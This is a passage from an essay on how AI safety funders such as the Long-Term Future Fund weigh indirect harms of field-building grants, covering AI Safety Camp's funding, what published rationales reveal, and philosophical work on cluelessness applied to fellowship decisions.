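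The fund then described itself as the camp's "most central and reliable funder". Less than three years later, AI Safety Camp (2024) announced that its ninth edition, with 130 participants in 26 projects, was running without funding. It needed $28,000 to run even a minimal version the next year and had raised $7,000 of that on Manifund. AI Safety Camp did not say in the appeal which funders had refused or why, though a reader of an earlier appeal had asked. In the discussion of the earlier appeal, one of the organisers said that the camp didn't really fit Open Philanthropy's programmes because it had no university affiliation and didn't select heavily for "highly promising young people". The organiser added that a colleague was preparing an application anyway.

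Commenters on AI Safety Camp's 2024 appeal tried to guess why funders had declined. Thomas Kwa thought there was a more than 30% chance that they had some good reason, and asked whether anyone had written the case against the camp. He then wrote a short one himself. He argued that MATS had become more prestigious and probably attracted the best applicants, and that the camp might be making poor use of mentors' time. He found only two papers from camp projects since 2021, and he doubted a co-organiser's ability to recognise good research.

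An organiser replied that the camp wasn't competing for MATS's mentors, since its project leads had applied for the role and many were little known. The organiser also said that papers were a poor measure of the camp's value, because most of it came from what participants learned. The organiser accepted any project that had a reasonable plan, might plausibly reduce AI risk and didn't have too large a downside, but gave no example of what would be too large. One participant in the previous camp regretted joining because they could have learned more elsewhere.

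An alumnus of the camp at Apollo Research, who might never have become a safety researcher without the camp, gave it €5,000. The donor had a low opinion of AI safety funders in general and didn't think a refusal from them was strong evidence that a project was bad.

Habryka eventually explained his own refusal in a comment, without mentioning any harm. He had assessed what he thought was the 2023 online camp, and almost none of the proposed projects or their leaders excited him. He considered funding only the few he liked, but there were too few, so he recommended against the grant. He still felt good about the earlier grants, but expected much less of camps after 2021.

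However, the fund's list of grants includes a December 2022 grant of $72,500 for participants' stipends at the 2023 online camp. Either Habryka was thinking of a later edition, or the fund made this grant despite his advice. The grant's one-line entry doesn't include any reasons.

AI Safety Camp survived and received $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, which Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* breaks down into $90,000 outright and $110,000 in matching funds. In a later appeal, the camp listed alumni jobs and internships at DeepMind and OpenAI and posts at safety nonprofits, but did not say what kind of work the alumni did at the labs.

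The only funder whose reasons became public had simply found the camp's projects weak. Before Habryka's comment, someone might reasonably have suspected that funders thought the camp harmful. Funders also had a plausible motive to avoid it, since a co-organiser had publicly criticised cooperation with frontier labs, worried that people associated those views with the camp, and resolved to word future criticism more carefully.

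### How often managers calculate

In 2023, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund guessed that the fund made explicit rough calculations for 5–20% of grants. Each manager decided whether a calculation was worthwhile, and it often wasn't if they had already evaluated several similar requests. Another manager had done calculations for whole classes of grants, including community-building, and used rules of thumb for individual grants.

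A third manager preferred to compare each application with a typical grant that was only just worth making. If an application cost three times as much, the manager asked whether three of these marginal grants would do more good. This method is quick, and it can account for harm if the manager remembers to consider it. But if both grants have the same side effects per dollar, those effects cancel out in the comparison, and the manager won't notice if both do more harm than good.

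At least two of the 20 rationales in the sample involved a calculation of a grant's value, which fits the manager's guess. One was Parikh's discount. Another was Gleave's estimate, which has no term for harm, that $20,000 a year would let a doctoral student do 2 to 8 more hours of productive work a week, at a cost of $50 to $200 an hour. Gleave would happily pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time, but leaned against paying $200. An unusually good or bad candidate could change these limits fourfold.

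A single calculation for a whole class of grants could include side effects that no individual write-up mentions, but the managers don't seem to have published one for field-building.

### Funders that publish less

Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support 2024* (2024) covers a grant of nearly $5 million in three sentences, which give the amount, describe BlueDot as a provider of online courses that help people increase the impact of their careers, and name the focus area. Open Philanthropy described two grants to MATS, totalling $2.4 million in May 2024, about as briefly, listing the programme's talks, workshops and mentoring. Neither page gives a reason to think the programme works, so we cannot infer from the absence of any reference to harm what the staff considered.

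The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table of grant amounts doesn't show any concerns evaluators had about side effects. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, some of which do field-building. Longview offers its report on those grants to people considering a donation of more than $100,000. Longview can be franker in that report than in public, but critics and smaller donors can't check whether it was.

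Manifund's regrantors post their reasons beside their grants. *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million. The largest recent grant for training was $100,000 from Richard Ngo to Apart Research, which helps technical people around the world start publishing safety research. Ngo wrote that hands-on experimentation was probably the best form of AI safety outreach and that Apart had done it really well. The list shows only the opening of longer comments, so readers can't use it to count the harms that regrantors mention.

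Neel Nanda's reason for giving $60,000 to a fellowship for AI bloggers does address the danger that one overly optimistic funder will pay for a project everyone else has rightly rejected. Nanda thought other funders had missed the project, so its lack of money didn't mean that they had examined it and found a problem. A regrantor who checks why a project lacks money is less likely to make that mistake.

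The new Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports with representative explanations of what it funded and why. EA Funds said to expect the first report before the end of 2026, but as of early December it does not seem to have appeared. The reports' totals will include private grants. The plan doesn't mention explaining refusals.

### Why silence is weak evidence

All 20 rationales in the sample are for funded projects. If evaluators rejected the proposals that worried them most, their most serious thinking about harm would be in the rejection files. Funders rarely publish those, understandably, because a public warning about an applicant could end that person's chances with every funder.

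The Long-Term Future Fund published nine fictionalised grants, resembling ones it had narrowly accepted or rejected, to show donors its borderline decisions without exposing anyone. One was $50,000 for a community-building project in Southeast Asia that had grown from 20 active members to more than 250. The fund presented this growth as an achievement, although an evaluator worried about dilution would want to know what the newcomers understood. The fund did not name a harm in any of the nine descriptions or say which projects it had accepted, and a reader asked for the decisions.

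Some projects are ruled out before a funder evaluates them. The head of the Long-Term Future Fund considered a narrower range of grants because of legal and reputational risk to the fund's host. The fund's *Closing the LTFF* gives grants to companies and grants for work close to policy as examples of the difficult cases. The rationales for the remaining grants would not show which proposals the head had stopped considering.

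Published rationales are also incomplete. The fund showed each one to the grantee before publishing it, which must have discouraged blunt remarks about a person's judgement. The rationales could still be frank, as when Habryka said he had low expectations of most work like the camp's. But from July 2021 grantees could opt out of public reports, and 52 did so for grants between January 2022 and April 2023.

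For that period the fund explained 15 grants at length and gave more than 200 others a line or so each. One of the short entries was for a $234,121 grant to test a London organisation that aimed to "10x the number of AI safety researchers". This grant called for a discussion of dilution as much as any, and the managers may well have had one, but readers can't tell from the entry.

A rough calculation shows that the omission of capabilities work from published rationales is weak evidence that evaluators ignore it. Suppose evaluators consider a grant's effect on capabilities work for 80% of field-building grants but write about it in only a tenth of those cases. Each rationale then has an 8% chance of mentioning the effect, and there is a 19% chance that 20 independent rationales would all omit it. If evaluators never considered it, all 20 would be certain to omit it, which is only about five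 times as likely. But if evaluators wrote about the effect in half of the cases where they considered it, 20 omissions in a row would be almost impossible.

The rationales aren't independent either, since a few managers at one fund wrote 18 of them and probably shared habits about what to include.

A funder could publish much better evidence, without naming anybody, by reporting how many applications it rejected, how many of those it rejected mainly because of possible harm, and which kinds of harm it feared. If 30 of 600 rejections were mainly because of possible harm, donors would know that the screening has some effect, and applicants would know that most rejections have other causes.

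### Evaluating the funds from outside

Donors who can't judge the Transformative AI Fund's grants themselves have no independent evaluation of the fund to rely on. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page lists it as a fund that donors can support through the platform, but does not recommend it because Giving What We Can has not evaluated it. The fund started in August 2026 and has almost no record to examine, and Giving What We Can doesn't apply its evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund to a new team. This caution is reasonable, but it leaves donors with an unevaluated fund in place of one that had been evaluated.

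In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund's managers were arranging for outside groups to review its training grants. Those groups would probably come from the wider effective altruism community, whose members know the field but also share many of its assumptions. One manager didn't think the fund had much data on what recipients were doing several years later, because it had made such grants in large numbers for only a few years. A longer record wouldn't help much in identifying harm if the fund didn't follow its grantees.

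An outside evaluator could learn more by reading a fund's internal files in confidence, including the rejections. If harm was the main reason for 5% of rejections, a random sample of 60 rejections would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such case. The evaluator could then check whether the fund applied the same standard to similar projects it accepted, and publish the result without identifying any applicant.

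## Reasons for leaving an indirect effect out of an evaluation

Evaluators have to leave some effects out because nobody can trace everything that follows from a grant. Funders seldom publish their reasons for leaving an effect out, but there are few enough possible reasons to test each one.

### Small effects

An indirect effect is small enough to ignore if counting it wouldn't change the decision, so how small it must be depends on how close the decision is. Suppose a fellowship is worth 20 units of safety work and the best other use of the money is worth 18. One side effect of −1 wouldn't change the decision, but three of them together would, and an evaluator who tests them one at a time will dismiss all three.

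The effects of field-building needn't fade with time, since someone who joins a student reading group may be leading a pretraining team years later. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), argues against the common assumption that effects fade, which the philosopher J. J. C. Smart illustrated by comparing remote consequences to the last ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. For example, helping someone across a road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which child a couple conceives, and the difference between two whole lives matters far more than the help.

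### Effects that every grant shares

If every grant has the same side effect, counting it won't change which grant is best, but it may change whether any is worth funding. For example, three programmes might each cost $100,000, which could do 5 units of good if spent outside field-building. Each programme might also send enough people into capabilities work to do 8 units of harm.

| Programme | Safety work | After subtracting the money's other use | After also subtracting the shared harm |
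|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 7 | −1 |
| B | 9 | 4 | −4 |
| C | 7 | 2 | −6 |

Counting the harm doesn't change how the three programmes rank, but it does change which ones get funded. A funder who ignores the harm would fund all three, while one who counts it would fund none, even though programmes A and B do more good than harm.

A grantmaker who must spend a fixed budget on field-building can therefore ignore the shared harm, but whoever sets the budget has to consider it. Coefficient Giving was deciding the size of a budget when it planned this year's increase in spending.

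Charity evaluators had a similar debate about benefits. In GiveWell's *Flow-through effects* (2013), Holden Karnofsky argued that people who receive help become better able to help others, and that these indirect benefits could "swamp" the direct ones. His main evidence was that quality of life had improved in nearly every measurable way since the Industrial Revolution. Toby Ord replied in the comments that showing indirect effects are good falls far short of showing they are large. Nick Beckstead replied that they are usually proportional to the direct benefit, in which case they don't change the ranking.

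Karnofsky offered a counterexample in which a donor chooses between a 10% chance of solving a problem that would save 1,000 lives and a 0.1% chance of solving one that would save a million. Counting only direct effects, the first option saves 100 lives on average and the second saves 1,000. But each person saved has a 1% chance of taking on one of the problems, with the same odds of success as the donor, so a thousand survivors would together have about a 1% chance of solving the bigger problem.

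Karnofsky concluded that the first option was about ten times better, but he overlooked the 90% chance that the donor fails and there are no survivors to help. Allowing for that chance, the first option saves about 1,100 lives and the second about 1,001. The indirect effects still close a tenfold gap, though Karnofsky accepted Beckstead's point that this happens only in unusual cases. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) also argues that flow-through effects narrow the apparent gaps between charities.

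Harms proportional to benefits preserve a ranking of programmes only if they are smaller than the benefits. If side effects cancel 80% of every programme's benefit, A is still the best of the three. If they amount to 120% of the benefit, A becomes the worst, because the programme with the largest benefit then does the most net harm.

### The cost of finding out

Measuring an effect is worthwhile if

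**chance that the answer changes the decision × gain from the better decision > cost of measuring.**

Suppose it costs $5,000 to look up a fellowship's past alumni. If there is a 5% chance that the results would lead a funder to move a $1 million grant to something worth $500,000 more, the search is worth $25,000. For a $20,000 grant with the same proportions, the search is worth only $500, so the funder should skip it. But if one search could inform decisions on 200 such grants, it would be worth $100,000.

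Cost is therefore a good reason not to investigate one small grant, but not a good reason to leave all grants of that type uninvestigated. The Long-Term Future Fund made hundreds of small grants. Linch Zhang, one of its managers, admitted that the fund hadn't tracked harmful grants well enough to name its ten worst, but said it was working on this.

An evaluation can leave out an indirect effect if estimating it wouldn't change the decision, even if the estimate would be easy to make. For example, someone who thinks a capabilities researcher does a hundredth as much harm as a safety researcher does good would support MATS whether 5% or 20% of its alumni went into capabilities work.

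### The funder's mandate

A funder can reasonably leave out an effect that its donors didn't ask it to consider, especially if somebody else is responsible for that effect. For example, a fund for reducing AI risk might leave out the loss to public health when a public health specialist moves into AI safety. But it can't leave out a grant's effect on capabilities work on these grounds, because a grant that makes dangerous AI arrive sooner works against the fund's purpose.

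Before leaving out an indirect harm, evaluators can ask whether they would count the effect if it were good. For example, Adam Gleave's case for funding David Krueger's laboratory rested partly on the laboratory's influence on other academics. An evaluator who credits a grant with such influence should also count harms that are equally indirect.

### Good and bad effects that cancel

An evaluator who says that good and bad effects cancel may have estimated both and found them roughly equal, in which case others can check the estimates. Or the evaluator may have estimated neither and assumed that they balance.

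Philosophers have argued about that assumption since James Lenman's paper "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), which attacked the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman*, he argued that many acts affect who will be born, and that those people's actions have unpredictable consequences of their own. The consequences we can foresee are "a drop in the ocean", so Lenman concluded that consequentialism can't guide us.

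Mason argues in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) that we have to treat unforeseeable consequences as cancelling out. Mason concedes that this principle has no independent defence, but says that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality altogether. Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we can't predict the results of a single act.

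Greaves distinguishes what will happen from what we should expect. Unforeseeable effects probably won't cancel out. If an act has 100 effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, their total will be about 8 away from zero on average. With 10,000 effects, it will be about 80 away. But the *expected* effect is still zero, because we have no more reason to expect +80 than −80. For every story in which helping someone across a road leads to the birth of a dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does.

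Greaves calls this "simple" cluelessness and considers it harmless. That view relies on assigning equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no evidence to favour any of them, a rule that can give contradictory answers. For example, the chance that an unseen book is red could be one in two, if the options are red and not red, or one in however many colours there are. Greaves argues that the rule is still safe when the possibilities are exactly symmetrical.

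"Complex" cluelessness arises when we have reasons to expect one option to have better unforeseen effects, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out mosquito nets. Saving children's lives affects population size. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and we have no reason to think they are equally strong.

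The effect of alumni who work on AI capabilities is a case of complex cluelessness. The main reason to expect harm is that their work leaves less time to make AI safe. But they might also help a more careful lab stay ahead, or prevent a sudden jump in AI's abilities later. Karnofsky argued in 2013 that faster technological and economic progress seemed safer at that point than slower progress. These arguments depend on separate facts about safety research, the labs and the economy, so they could cancel out only by coincidence, and an evaluator can't assume that they do.

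The fellowship also changes who meets whom in Berkeley, and so perhaps who is born there. An evaluator can ignore these effects because nobody has reason to think they favour funding the fellowship or rejecting it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes, which would make even these effects hard to dismiss.

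William MacAskill and others think we should expect the effects nobody has thought of yet to cancel out, since we don't know whether they are good or bad. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026) replies that each newly discovered way for a project to backfire is evidence about what else people have missed, so we should no longer expect the unknown effects to cancel out. An evaluator doesn't have to settle this to count alumni who go on to work on AI capabilities, because people have worried about that effect for years.

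### When the sign is unknown

If a fellowship's effect on the pace of AI is equally likely to be worth +30 or −30 units, its expected value is zero. If the loss is 60% likely and the gain 40%, the expected value is −6, which could change the result of a close evaluation. So an evaluator who doesn't know the sign of an effect still needs to consider which sign is more likely.

When someone worried that the Long-Term Future Fund's grants might do harm, Zhang replied that it wouldn't be true to call donating "definitely net positive". Speaking personally, Zhang doubted that any action meant to improve the long-term future could have much more than a 60% or 70% chance of doing so. Zhang thought the most obvious way to fail was to advance AI capabilities more than safety. Zhang later warned against relying on those percentages and considered almost anything from just over 50% to about 90% defensible.

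Another participant described less obvious ways a safety research grant could backfire. Labs might push capabilities further because their models are safer, or the research might prevent a small disaster that would have prompted the world to act.

Whether to make a grant depends on how good or bad the possible outcomes are, as well as how likely they are. If a grant has a 60% chance of a good outcome worth 10 units and a 40% chance of a bad one, its expected value is +2 if the bad outcome is worth −10, but −2 if it is worth −20.

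Zhang compared a grantmaker's career to many flips of a slightly biased coin. If each of 100 independent grants has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm, the total is positive 97% of the time. Zhang said real grants are riskier because one terrible grant could outweigh all the others, grants based on the same theory could fail together, and a grantmaker may not make enough important grants for luck to even out. If field-building speeds up AI more than it helps safety, making 100 field-building grants is little safer than making one.

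### Acting on a best guess

Philosophers and grantmakers disagree about how to handle this kind of uncertainty. To compare their answers, suppose a fellowship adds 20 safety researchers and 5 capabilities researchers. On a mild view, the harm each capabilities researcher does is 0.12 times the good each safety researcher does, so the fellowship's net value equals that of 19.4 safety researchers. On a severe view, the ratio is 10, so the net value is −30.

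An evaluator can choose a probability p for the severe view and calculate the expected value:

**19.4 − 49.4p.**

If p is 20%, the fellowship is worth about +9.5, and the funder should pay for it unless the money would do more good elsewhere. The value falls as p rises, reaching zero at 39% and −5.3 at 50%.

*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, defends this approach by arguing that high stakes we can't see don't undermine ordinary judgements of expected value. The approach also gives critics a number they can dispute.

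DiGiovanni objects that the number is arbitrary, because an evaluator may have no better reason to choose 20% than 45%, yet the decision depends on it. Critics answer that everyday decisions have the same problem, since nobody has ruled out every unimagined way a sandwich could kill them. DiGiovanni replies that all reasonable ways of filling the gaps in our knowledge give the same answer about whether to eat the sandwich, but different answers about how to do the most good for the world. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a 2026 critique, says it is unclear where the line between those cases falls.

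### Using a range of probabilities

An evaluator who can't justify a single value of p can use every reasonable value. One option is then better than another only if it is better at every value in the range. If p could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, the fellowship is worth between +4.6 and +14.5, so the funder should prefer it to doing nothing. If p could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, the fellowship is worth between −5.3 and +14.5, so neither funding nor rejecting it is better. Under the most permissive rule Greaves considers, the funder may then do either.

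The funder may still be able to rank two grants, even if it can't tell whether either is better than nothing. A fellowship that adds 15 safety researchers and the same 5 capabilities researchers is worth 5 units less at every value of p, so it is the worse grant.

DiGiovanni's *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) uses ranges of values to evaluate research on AI control, with numbers that DiGiovanni says are "pulled out of thin air". In one example, the research makes a takeover by AI two percentage points less likely and control by benevolent humans one point more likely. If the AI's future is worth 0.7, the research is worth +0.0058 when the benevolent humans' future is worth 2, and −0.0122 when it is worth 0.2. DiGiovanni thinks we know so little about such values that concern for the good of everyone gives us no reason to prefer any action to any other.

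Greaves and MacAskill don't think any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which $100 spent on reducing AI risk saves only 0.001 lives. DiGiovanni thinks they underrate the chance that such work backfires. Greaves has also pointed out that choosing a job or a degree involves the same kind of conflicting reasons, and that few people find this paralysing.

If DiGiovanni is right, the funder can't make a case for the fellowship's benefits or against its side effects. The argument therefore doesn't justify counting the 20 safety researchers while ignoring the other 5.

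A competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument drew 76 essays. Aldred's *Results cluelessness critiques competition* (2026) reports that the judges withheld the top prize of up to $50,000 because the essays hadn't significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, and another, Jesse Clifton, had supplied key points in the argument, so the judges' verdict is weak evidence that the argument withstands the critiques.

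Two of the winning essays suggest ways to choose when ranges overlap. The first-place essay rules out options that aren't the best at any value of p. Suppose the funder could pay for half the fellowship, which would have half its effects but lose 1 unit to fixed costs. At every value of p, tossing a coin to decide between the full grant and no grant has an expected value 1 unit higher than that of the half-size grant. The half-size grant is therefore a mistake, though one judge doubted that people who use ranges must value coin tosses this way.

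Magnus Vinding's essay measures how strongly the ranges favour one option, for example by dividing the difference between their midpoints by the sum of their half-widths. If doing nothing is worth zero, the fellowship's range of −5.3 to +14.5 scores 0.46. A score above 1 would mean that the fellowship was better than doing nothing at every value of p. One of the judges thought the ends of such ranges were too vague for even this measure to guide a decision.

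### Setting some effects aside

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) propose setting aside the people for whom we can't tell which option is better and deciding on the basis of everyone else. In their example, donating to a malaria charity is worth 10 units to a child whose life it saves, and donating to a wish-granting charity is worth 1 unit to a sick child. Effects on future generations could be worth anything from −100 to +50, so we can't rank the donations if we count everyone. If we set future generations aside, the malaria donation is better, because it is worth 10 units rather than 1.

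Setting people aside one by one can lead us to choose the option that does less good. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit and gives 10 units to either Bob or Carol, while option B gives 20 units to whichever of the two A leaves out. If we have no idea whom A leaves out, we can't tell which option is better for Bob or for Carol. Setting both aside leaves only Ann, who prefers A. But B does 20 units of good in total and A only 11, whoever gets what. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer to compare the options for the largest groups about which we can reach a verdict. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the person-by-person version. One of the competition's judges praised that essay for starting from the idea that our reasons to help come from individual people.

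Neither version lets an evaluator count the fellowship's safety alumni but leave out its capabilities alumni. Both groups affect the same people, namely everyone alive when powerful AI arrives and everyone born later. If the evaluator can't tell whether the fellowship makes those people better or worse off, the evaluation leaves out both the benefit from the 20 safety alumni and the harm from the 5 capabilities alumni. That leaves mostly the value of the training and stipends to the fellows, and malaria nets would almost certainly do more good for the same money.

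Kollin and colleagues accept that their approach favours causes with near-term benefits. A commenter on the forum post about *Bracketing Cluelessness* doubts that AI risk work could compete with the best animal welfare projects once far-future effects are set aside. The fellowship's best chance of competing is through its effects on people alive today. If the evaluator is confident that the fellowship makes these people safer on balance, the evaluator counts its effects on them, including any harm from alumni who work on AI capabilities.
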